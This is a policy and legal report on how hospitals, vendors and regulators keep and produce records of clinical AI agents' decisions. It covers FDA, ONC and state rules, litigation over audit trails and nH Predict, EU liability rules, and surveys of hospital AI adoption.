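Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed set of tests every night. This would catch large changes quickly, but a small change might go undetected for weeks. Patients treated in the meantime would have received advice from a version that nobody had assessed. The model version in each decision record would help the hospital find those patients.

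Device manufacturers often cannot see how an outside model was built. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential "master file", which a manufacturer could cite in its application with the developer's permission. The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, commitments to announce updates, and whether audit logs are available.

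That last item is the paper's most direct reference to the evidence an auditor needs, but a file stating that logs are available would not oblige the developer to keep them for any particular time or show them to a hospital. The hospital would not see the file either. FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make the files useful. Large device manufacturers could provide one incentive by choosing models whose developers submit these files. Hospitals have a more direct route through their contracts, which Hall Render already advises organisations using these tools to review for audit rights and notice of updates.

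### What the comments asked for

FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies. The most prominent positions concern risk and responsibility, not logging, but some would affect what companies and hospitals need to record.

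Groups representing providers want FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Developers are best equipped to evaluate the model itself, but hospitals hold much of the evidence about its use. For example, a developer would not know that a laboratory had corrected a creatinine result unless the hospital's systems passed the correction on. Making developers responsible would therefore require hospitals to share more data with them.

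The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the grid to guide risk management but opposes using it as a new system of device classes. The business group wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on each axis, because otherwise two manufacturers could place similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around them.

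The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the assessment to consider whether a person reviews the output before clinical action is taken, and how qualified that person is. This is reasonable, since a specialist who checks a dose reduces the danger of a wrong one. But a manufacturer that claims a lower risk on this basis should have to show that the review happens, which would require records of who approved or changed each recommendation and how long they took.

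Device manufacturers resisted detailed monitoring rules in an earlier FDA consultation, in 2025, on how AI devices perform in real use. Their trade group AdvaMed argued that the existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. The existing rules do make manufacturers investigate complaints, but they are much weaker when nobody complains or when no one kept the data the software read, which an investigator would need.

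## What do other US federal and state rules require?

Most other US rules on clinical AI require someone to disclose its use, check it for bias or have a person review its output. These rules produce documents about a tool or an organisation's policies, but rarely a record of what the tool did for an individual patient. The most detailed federal disclosure requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

### What EHR vendors had to disclose about AI

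The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the criteria for certifying EHR software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

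ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required vendors from January 2025 to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they supplied with a certified EHR. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) defines predictive tools to include technology that supports decisions with models that learn relationships from training or example data. An agent that recommends doses would meet that definition if the EHR vendor supplied it. The table groups the attributes and gives invented entries for the enoxaparin agent.

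| Attributes | What the vendor had to disclose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and output | Who developed and funded the tool, and what it produces | Recommends a dose of enoxaparin |
| Purpose | Intended users and patients, and the tool's role in the decision | For adults in hospital; a doctor approves each dose |
| Warnings | Unsuitable uses, known risks and limits | Not for patients on dialysis |
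| Training data | Who was included and excluded, which demographic details the tool uses, how representative the data was and how well it fits the intended setting | Records from eight hospitals; few patients over 85 |
| Fairness | Steps to reduce bias | Developers compared errors by sex and ethnicity |
| Testing | Who tested the tool on outside data, and how well it performed | Correct dose in 96% of cases at a ninth hospital |
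| Maintenance | How often the vendor checks and updates it | Every three months |

The entry on training data could help explain a pattern of errors, such as misjudged kidney function in very old patients. But the table would be the same for every patient. It would not include the creatinine of 1.1 or when the agent read it, so a hospital could have all 31 attributes and still be unable to reconstruct any individual recommendation.

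### Why ONC is removing the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven. One of the revisions would have eliminated the source attributes, which ONC calls AI "model cards". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives two of ONC's reasons: nobody had shown that the attributes were clinically useful, and removing them fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

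The proposal would also have removed the criterion for audit reports, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Hospitals use these reports to sort and read their EHR's access log, so removing this criterion would have hindered most investigations more than removing the model cards.

The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, is narrower. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements, the group that includes audit reports, but removed the source attributes and the vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both still apply to vendors until the rule takes effect on 28 December, the date given in *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's review for Congress.

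Nonalgorithmic's commentary on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the model cards. Vendors were happier with the rule as a whole. The EHR Association welcomed ONC's adoption of several of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention model cards.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Clinicians probably did rarely open the cards, but some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A purchasing committee needs to know how a vendor selected its training data, even if a doctor treating a patient does not. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is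 for the whole rule, so the cost of the cards alone can't be worked out from it.

The third argument leaves a gap, because the FDA exempts some decision support from its device rules. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and benefited more from a requirement that applied to every certified product.

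ONC wants to make EHRs easier for outside software to use. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says future criteria should "move beyond read-only interactions" and mentions the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to data and tools. If ONC writes criteria for software that can change a patient's record, it could also require a log entry naming both the agent and the person it acts for.

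### The nondiscrimination rule

The rule ONC pointed to, 45 CFR 92.210, implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits hospitals, insurers and other health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, whether an AI agent or a printed chart.

Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make ongoing reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

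The rule does not ban these inputs. The Cockcroft-Gault formula that the enoxaparin agent used includes age and sex, for medical reasons. The health department has said that it regards race with more suspicion than age, which more often has an evidence-based clinical purpose. An older equation for kidney function shows why. It multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black:

```
without the race factor:  27
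with the race factor:     27 x 1.159 = 31
```

If an agent used that equation with a cut-off of 30, a Black patient would get enoxaparin twice a day, while an otherwise identical patient who was not Black would get it once a day. Kidney specialists replaced the equation in 2021 with one that leaves out race, but some software may still use the old one.

The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts". When the health department published it in 2024, it listed factors it might consider: the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating tools. A hospital using the enoxaparin agent would be in a good position if it could produce:

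- an inventory showing when it found out that the agent uses age and sex;
- its questions to the vendor about these inputs, and the replies;
- a comparison of the agent's doses and errors across groups of patients;
- minutes showing who approved the agent and what they changed;
- complaints about possible bias, and what the hospital did about them.

The source attributes helped with the first two items, because vendors had to disclose whether a tool used race, sex and similar details. ONC has cited the nondiscrimination rule as a safeguard while removing a source of information that hospitals could use to comply with it.

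Agents also make the inventory less reliable. A fixed formula has a list of inputs, but an agent may read a clinical note that begins "72-year-old Black man", even though nobody designed it to use race. To test whether race affects the agent's recommendations, a hospital could take the stored text of past cases, change only the patient's stated race, and rerun each case many times. If the recommended doses changed, the hospital would have found a problem it could not have found in the vendor's documents. But the regulation does not require hospitals to store that text, and a hospital that kept only final recommendations could not run the test on its own past cases.

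### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is the first US state to allow a chatbot to renew prescriptions with no doctor involved, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). Doctronic, the company behind the chatbot, and Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced the pilot in January 2026.

Under the announced terms, the system may renew about 190 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The list excludes drugs for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, as well as injections, so the chatbot could not renew enoxaparin. A renewal costs the patient $4 and has four steps:

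1. The system confirms that the patient is in Utah.
2. It retrieves the patient's prescription history and shows which drugs it can renew.
3. It asks the clinical questions that a doctor would ask before renewing the drug.
4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy, or refers the patient to a doctor if it is unsure.

Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the system can renew drugs in that class by itself, which puts it at the highest level of autonomy for this narrow task.

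State and federal law do not normally allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A state cannot waive federal law, so Utah's pilot depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

**Records and reports.** Utah's 2024 AI law, which created the programme for such trials, requires participants to report immediately any incident that harms a consumer, breaches privacy or involves unauthorised use of data. It leaves other reporting and record-keeping requirements to the state office's rules and the office's agreement with each company. The state can therefore tailor the records to the product, but the statute itself does not guarantee that anyone will keep the evidence needed to reconstruct a renewal.

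Suppose a man takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, and a second doctor prescribes spironolactone. Both drugs can raise potassium, and together they can raise it dangerously. The chatbot renews the lisinopril, and a week later he is in hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm. An investigator would need the prescription history as the chatbot received it, because the spironolactone may have been added to the database only after the renewal. They would also need the chatbot's exact questions and the man's answers. If the chatbot never asked about new drugs, the fault is in its design. The case is harder to judge if it asked and he forgot to mention the spironolactone.

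Before the launch, Doctronic gave the state a comparison of its system with clinicians on 500 urgent care cases, in which the treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time. This is weak evidence that automatic renewals are safe. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still safe, and agreement with a clinician doesn't show how the patient fared.

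The review of 250 renewals is more relevant because it tests the actual task, but the number is small. Even if the doctors found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%:

```
chance of no errors in 250 renewals at an error rate of 1.2%:
0.988^250 = 0.05
```

At that rate, 10,000 later renewals would include about 120 errors. Many might be harmless, and doctors also make mistakes when they renew prescriptions in a hurry. But the first 250 reviews cannot rule out rare, serious errors, so the state needs doctors to keep checking a sample of later renewals. It also needs a way to learn which patients were harmed.

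**Physicians' objections.** Constantin reports that Utah's medical board wants the pilot halted. When the state announced the pilot, John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that AI used without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients and doctors. One good reason for caution is that a patient with a stable condition may see a doctor only for renewals. The doctor might notice swollen ankles or order an overdue blood test, and the patient wouldn't know to mention either to a chatbot.

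On the other side, patients who can't get an appointment may run out of a drug they need. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) describes the aim as easing a severe shortage of clinicians. To settle the dispute, the state would have to compare the chatbot's patients with similar patients who renew in the usual way, counting missed doses as well as drug injuries so that the harm done by waiting is included.

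### State laws on disclosure and human review

Two of the four Texas and California laws in the table regulate AI in ordinary care, and the other two regulate its use in insurance coverage decisions.

| Law and start date | Who must comply | Main duties | What an auditor might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices | Label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message | The label on the message |
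| Texas SB 1188, September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Review records created with AI and tell patients about its use | A disclosure form and perhaps a signature in the chart |
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | Health plans and insurers | Consider the patient's individual circumstances, leave denials on medical grounds to a licensed clinician and let regulators inspect the AI tool | Written policies, periodic reviews of the tool and the clinician's decision |
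| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | Companies that review requests for coverage | Keep automated systems from making any part of an adverse decision, and let the insurance commissioner audit their use | The reviewer's decision and the results of an audit |

The enoxaparin recommendation would come under Texas SB 1188, which expressly covers AI recommendations on a course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. The doctor would have to review what the agent wrote and disclose the use of AI. Neither duty requires anyone to store the creatinine value or the agent's queries, so a doctor could comply fully and still be unable to show a year later what the recommendation was based on.

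But SB 1188 may affect where a hospital keeps its logs. Since January 2026, it has required covered organisations to keep their electronic health records physically in the United States, including records held by a cloud company. An agent's log can contain much of a patient's chart, so a Texas hospital should find out where its AI vendor stores that log and any backups.

California's AB 3030 would not apply to the recommendation, because the agent addressed it to a doctor. If the hospital used generative AI to write to the woman about her kidney results, the law would require a label unless a professional reviewed the message. This exemption is sensible, since the professional who approves a message takes responsibility for it, but it makes compliance hard to check afterwards. If a message has no label, only a log of the review would show whether a nurse had read it or the hospital had broken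 the law.

### AI in coverage decisions

Insurers use algorithms to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary, and patients have sued some insurers for doing so. The California and Texas coverage laws differ in how much they let the software do. California allows an AI tool to help assess a request, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars automated systems from making such decisions "wholly or partly", but lets companies use them for administrative support and fraud detection.

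The Texas wording could be hard to apply. Suppose software sorts requests into "approve" and "needs review", and a doctor denies 95% of the second group after an average of 40 seconds each. The company could say that the doctor made every decision, while a patient could argue that the software had partly made them. Beyond the signature on the denial, a regulator would need to know what the software showed the doctor, how long the review took and how often the doctor disagreed with the software.

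Records from a Medicare pilot called WISeR show how useful such figures are. Private companies in six states use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, and their pay depends partly on the savings from denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained documents about the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months, over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

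In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. Human review changed the result for many patients, although 58% is not the AI's error rate, because a cautious system might pass every unclear case to a person. This percentage can be calculated only because the pilot recorded the AI's decisions as well as the final ones.

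### Can federal law override the state laws?

Federal law already limits the reach of state laws such as California's SB 1120. That law applies to plans the state regulates, but many large employers pay for their workers' care directly, and the federal law on employee benefits largely exempts their plans from state insurance law. Federal standards also displace most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. The 78-year-old woman in the enoxaparin case could well have a Medicare Advantage plan. If so, federal rules require the plan to consider her individual medical history, and a physician or other suitable professional must review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

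Members of Congress and President Trump have tried to override state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on enforcing these laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws. It listed subjects the proposal should leave to the states, such as child safety, but healthcare was not among them.

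Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the executive order does not release hospitals and insurers from complying with state laws. If Congress overrode the state laws on clinical AI, patients could lose the right to be told about its use, but hospitals would lose little evidence about individual decisions because those laws require them to keep little.

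## Who must produce the record when a patient is harmed?

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant records that it holds or controls. Courts have applied this rule to EHR access logs, and it should also cover an AI agent's logs if anyone has kept them. For products marketed after 9 December 2026, a new EU law lets courts presume that a product is defective if its maker withholds relevant evidence.

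### How a patient's lawyer obtains evidence

The woman in the enoxaparin case could sue the doctor and hospital for malpractice, the AI vendor for a defective product, or all of them. To win a malpractice claim, she would have to prove that her care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused the bleed. Her case would depend largely on what the doctor could see at 09:15. A product claim would depend more on what information the agent received and how the agent used it.

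An injured patient's lawyer would probably start with her chart, which she has a right to see. Most other evidence comes from discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence. Lawyers can request documents, send written questions, examine witnesses under oath and subpoena outsiders. In federal court, a request must be relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, have broadly similar rules.

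A hospital may refuse to produce privileged material. In most states, this includes what clinicians say at mortality conferences, which is protected so that they can speak frankly. The protection generally does not cover records that the hospital's systems create in the ordinary course of care, so the agent's log entries are much harder to withhold than the hospital's later analysis of them. If the hospital repeatedly reran the case for its own review, it might be able to keep the results confidential.

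### How audit trails became evidence

*Vargas v. Lee* (2019) is a leading New York decision on when a hospital must produce an EHR's access log, which lawyers call an audit trail. Jose Vargas had surgery on his left foot at Wyckoff Heights Medical Center in Brooklyn on 1 May 2012. He alleged that the hospital took too long to treat the loss of blood supply that followed, and that he lost his leg from the knee down as a result.

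His lawyers asked for the audit trail for 1 to 17 May. A trial judge refused in 2015, reasoning that parties do not routinely have to produce such data without good cause. The lawyers tried again after finding that the hospital had given them an incomplete file and called it complete. The hospital then produced more than 1,400 pages and argued that the audit trail would only duplicate them, and the judge refused again.

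In March 2019 the Appellate Division reversed that decision and ordered the hospital to produce the trail. In a passage quoted by AHIMA, the health information managers' association, the court pointed out that federal and state law require hospitals to keep an audit trail. Vargas's complaint was about delay, so the times when staff looked at the chart were relevant.

After the ruling, the person asking for the trail still has to show that it is likely to contain something useful, so patients have no automatic right to it. A later appeal court, quoted in a 2025 decision of the New York courts, said that *Vargas* had merely applied settled principles.

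*Harms v. Lewis* (2026) shows how a plaintiff can establish grounds for obtaining audit trails during a case. Florence Harms sued two healthcare organisations over her husband's death. Their representatives swore that the audit trails were no longer available, and in 2023 an appeal court upheld the dismissal of her first motion because she had offered only conjecture. When her lawyers then questioned the representatives under oath, their answers contradicted parts of their sworn statements and suggested that some of the data might still exist. In April 2026 the court upheld an order to produce audit trails from storage, the policies for keeping them, and witnesses who understood the system.

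### What the same demand would reach in an AI case

In October 2025, the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company told Medical Economics, in *The new malpractice frontier*, that there had been no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. Applying the audit trail decisions to AI agents therefore means reasoning by analogy.

The analogy is strong. In *Vargas*, the hospital could argue that the chart already contained the information. In the enoxaparin case, the chart might show only the corrected creatinine of 2.1, and the agent's input might be the only direct evidence that it had read 1.1. A judge would have difficulty calling that input a duplicate. The patient's lawyer could also keep the request narrow by asking only for what the agent received and produced about this patient on one morning.

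But a lawyer who copied the wording from *Vargas* and asked only for the "audit trail" might get just the EHR's access log, with no creatinine value and no doctor's name. The request should cover everything in the decision record, including earlier versions of the laboratory results and the exact text sent to the model.

If the chart does not mention an AI agent, the patient's lawyer might not know to ask for its records. The patient could sue over what looks like an ordinary dosing error and learn about the software only when someone questions the doctor.

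### When a vendor holds the log or someone has deleted it

Under the federal rules, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". If the hospital's contract entitles it to copies of the vendor's logs, a court would probably treat those logs as under the hospital's control, even though they are stored on another company's servers. Without such a contract, the patient's lawyer may have to subpoena the vendor or add it to the lawsuit. The developer of the underlying model may hold further evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, and is likely to object that some of it is a trade secret. Courts can respond by limiting who may read the material.

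A company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to preserve its records until a contract, subpoena or other legal obligation imposes one. A vendor that deletes its logs every 30 days could therefore destroy evidence before the patient's lawyer learns it exists. A hospital that expects a lawsuit should immediately tell the vendor to stop deleting its logs.

Even hospitals that still have the evidence may struggle to assemble it. *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026) reports a survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, run by Kiteworks, the security company Balonis works for. Half said they could not produce, within one business day, a complete record of the data their AI systems had accessed. This suggests that many would have to piece the record together, but not that half would fail to comply with a court order, since courts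 usually allow weeks.

The legal consequences of losing a log depend on when and why it was lost. A party must preserve evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, and routine deletion before then is usually lawful. If a party later fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence and loses it irreplaceably, a federal court may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court may tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. New York courts can allow a similar inference after a negligent loss.

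If a patient has a serious bleed the day after an AI-recommended dose, the hospital has good reason to expect a claim and should save the whole decision record then, without waiting for a lawyer's letter. If nobody connects the bleed with the dose, the record will stay on its usual deletion schedule.

### What plaintiffs have obtained about nH Predict

The most informative American dispute over evidence about a health algorithm involves an insurer, not a hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the AI program nH Predict to deny coverage for care after a hospital stay. The surviving claims are for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions, but the plaintiffs allege that the program made them. UnitedHealth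 denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge in Minnesota divided the requested evidence as follows:

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for and whether its purpose was to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| The names of the people who developed and approved it | |
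| Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Savings it expected on care after hospital stays when it bought naviHealth | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
| Evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of staff who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |

UnitedHealth said it had not used nH Predict before July 2019 and wanted to withhold documents from before then. The judge ordered it to produce many of the documents from as far back as 2017, because a change in its practices when it started using the program could support the plaintiffs' case. She cited a Senate investigation as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict.

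The exclusion of the source code and data is a limited setback for future patients, because the plaintiffs' remaining claims are about who made the decisions, and the judge was not persuaded that the code was relevant to that. A patient who claimed that an agent's design was defective would have a better argument for seeing its rules and test data.

Design and oversight documents can show what a company intended, but a plaintiff also has to show what happened in a particular case, and the best evidence of that is a record of the individual decision.

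The case also shows how long the search for evidence can take. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) gave UnitedHealth until 6 and 20 May to finish complying with parts of the March order. By then the parties were arguing about the bids UnitedHealth submits to Medicare to price its plans. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs wanted the bids to calculate how much members had overpaid, and UnitedHealth objected.

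On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to add the defence that courts should not award damages based on prices filed with a regulator. The court also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October. After almost three years, nobody had decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors.

### The EU's new product liability rules

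The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, so an agent already on sale may fall outside the new rules. EU countries must write the new directive into national law by the same date.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. The vendor of the enoxaparin agent could therefore be liable without having been negligent. The patient would have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered an injury and that the defect caused it. National law still governs negligence by doctors and hospitals, but a hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

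Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a patient who would otherwise receive thousands of lines of raw logs. This is a substantial change for the many European countries that have no equivalent of American discovery.

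Article 10 gives the vendor a reason to comply. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the vendor fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

Under the directive's recitals, the second ground includes a product that lacks legally required means of logging its operation. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies to medical devices in August 2028, a vendor that ignores it could find it harder to defend an injury claim. A court must also presume a defect or causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

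The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If a vendor deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum, it could argue that it has withheld nothing. The directive does not make clear whether a court should then presume a defect. If the patient sues only the vendor, national law determines whether she can obtain the hospital's records. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order both providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, but withdrew it in 2025.

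In the enoxaparin case, disclosure might help both sides. The log would show that the agent read 1.1 and calculated the dose correctly, which would defeat a claim that it had misread the result. The patient could still argue that a dosing product is defective if it does not recheck a dose when the laboratory corrects the result used to calculate it.

### Logs can disappear before the deadline for suing

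The table assumes an error on 1 March 2029 and an injury that the patient notices immediately.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2029 | A log kept for six months expires |
| 1 September 2031 | Ordinary deadline for a malpractice claim in New York, two and a half years after the error |
| 1 March 2032 | Ordinary deadline for an injury claim in England, or a claim under the new EU directive, three years after the patient knew enough to sue |
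| 1 March 2035 | A log kept for six years expires |
| 1 March 2050 | Ordinary deadline in England if the patient was born on the day of the error, three years after turning 18 |

A log kept for six months would be gone two years before the earliest of these deadlines. Several rules can extend the time. In New York, the period may start only when the patient finishes continuous treatment for the same condition. Claims under the EU directive normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

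Many hospitals keep access logs for six years because of HIPAA, which is long enough for most claims by adults but not for those of newborns. The laboratory's copy of the original result may not last long enough either, because federal rules require US laboratories to keep test reports for at least two years, although some states require longer. A hospital that treats children would be wise to keep their decision records until the patients are well into adulthood, or at least to save the record of any case with a serious injury.

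### Who should be responsible?

On 29 October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among developers, physicians and health systems. Balonis emphasises that the framework is a policy position, not a statute. It cannot change the outcome of a lawsuit unless legislators or courts adopt its ideas.

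Under the AMA's framework, health systems are responsible for how they select, introduce, govern and monitor AI. Physicians are responsible for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise, but their oversight cannot make up for poor evidence or bad system design. The AMA wants developers to take more responsibility for harm their products cause. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which make one party cover another's legal costs. Such clauses may leave a hospital paying for a vendor's mistake.

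*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If an organisation requires a particular product, the AMA thinks that organisation or the vendor should be liable for the product's harmful errors.

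In one of the AMA's examples, which closely resembles the enoxaparin case, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the doctor cannot verify the inputs. Blaming the doctor for approving the dose at 09:15 would be unfair, but the doctor may share responsibility for what happened after the laboratory corrected its results. If doctors were shielded from liability only when they used the AI properly, the record would matter more, because someone would have to prove what the doctor saw and did.

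The shield could also leave a patient with nobody to sue. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case about a death after heart screening, in which the software's developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If the law also shielded the doctor in such a case, the patient's family might recover nothing. The AMA's proposal makes sense only if legislators shift responsibility to vendors and health systems when they reduce it for doctors.

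A 2026 proposal in *Nature* would assign responsibility according to the AI's role in care. Under it, a doctor would presumably bear more responsibility if the agent only reported the patient's kidney clearance than if it placed the order itself. A court would need to know which of these the agent did in the case at hand, and that information would not be in a product brochure.

### Do fuller logs create more liability?

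A hospital's lawyers might reasonably advise it to keep less data and delete logs on a lawful schedule, so that there is less evidence to use against it. A detailed log could show that a doctor approved a recommended dose four seconds after it appeared, or that the hospital had recorded 30 similar errors and done nothing. Patients' lawyers could use the approval times of thousands of other decisions to argue that human review was a formality. Producing the logs also costs money and may expose other patients' data.

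Missing logs can also hurt a defendant. In the enoxaparin case, the log that shows 1.1 is the doctor's best defence. In a 2019 New York malpractice case, the defendants asked for audit trails because the patient's account of when staff gave antibiotics differed from the chart. The law firm Ganfer Shore calls an audit trail a potential "silver bullet" for either side.

A legal handbook quoted in a 2016 New York court decision is too optimistic about audit trails, even for EHRs, as the years of argument in *Harms* show. It lists audit trails among the ways EHRs reduce providers' liability and says that nobody can erase them. An AI vendor, however, may be able to delete its logs with a routine setting.

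Logs are more likely to help a hospital if its care is good, because they can show that its doctors reviewed the AI's recommendations carefully instead of approving everything. The hospitals with the strongest financial reason to delete their logs are therefore the ones whose patients most need them. Voluntary logging is unlikely to solve this problem, which is a good argument for a law requiring hospitals to keep logs at least until the deadline for patients to sue has passed.

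## What have hospitals done?

Most US hospitals now use some form of AI, and many are piloting or running agents. They have done more to approve and test AI tools than to keep records of individual decisions. The independent national surveys cover testing but not record-keeping, so the main figures on records come from companies that sell security software.

### How far agents have spread

Imprivata, which sells software that controls access to hospital systems, commissioned a survey of 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), 28% said their organisation already used AI agents, 44% were piloting or testing them, and another 21% expected to deploy them within a year.

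Other estimates are much lower. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026) cites a December 2025 Microsoft study in which only 3% of health system leaders were actively deploying agents, while about 75% were focused on pilots and exploration. Agents probably spread in the nine months between the two publications, but the respondents may also have meant different things by "agent". Imprivata's respondents estimated that agents were involved in about a third of clinical operational workflows, which is hard to believe if only 28% of organisations had any in production.

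The best independent source on AI in US hospitals is the American Hospital Association's annual IT survey, but its 2025 questions had no category for agents. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the answers of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI and 77% used generative AI.

| Use of AI | Share of hospitals |
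|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded consultations | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |
| Requests for insurers' approval | 30% |

The enoxaparin agent would count as recommending treatments, but so would a simple statistical model. The survey also closed in October 2025, before more than a year of rapid change.

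### Tools that the IT department never approved

In the most quoted result of Imprivata's survey, 72% of organisations deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. This is a share of organisations, not of agents. Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*, reports that they do so "at least sometimes", so one unapproved app could be enough for an organisation to be included. The transcription tool that joined the Ontario hospital's liver rounds would probably have counted.

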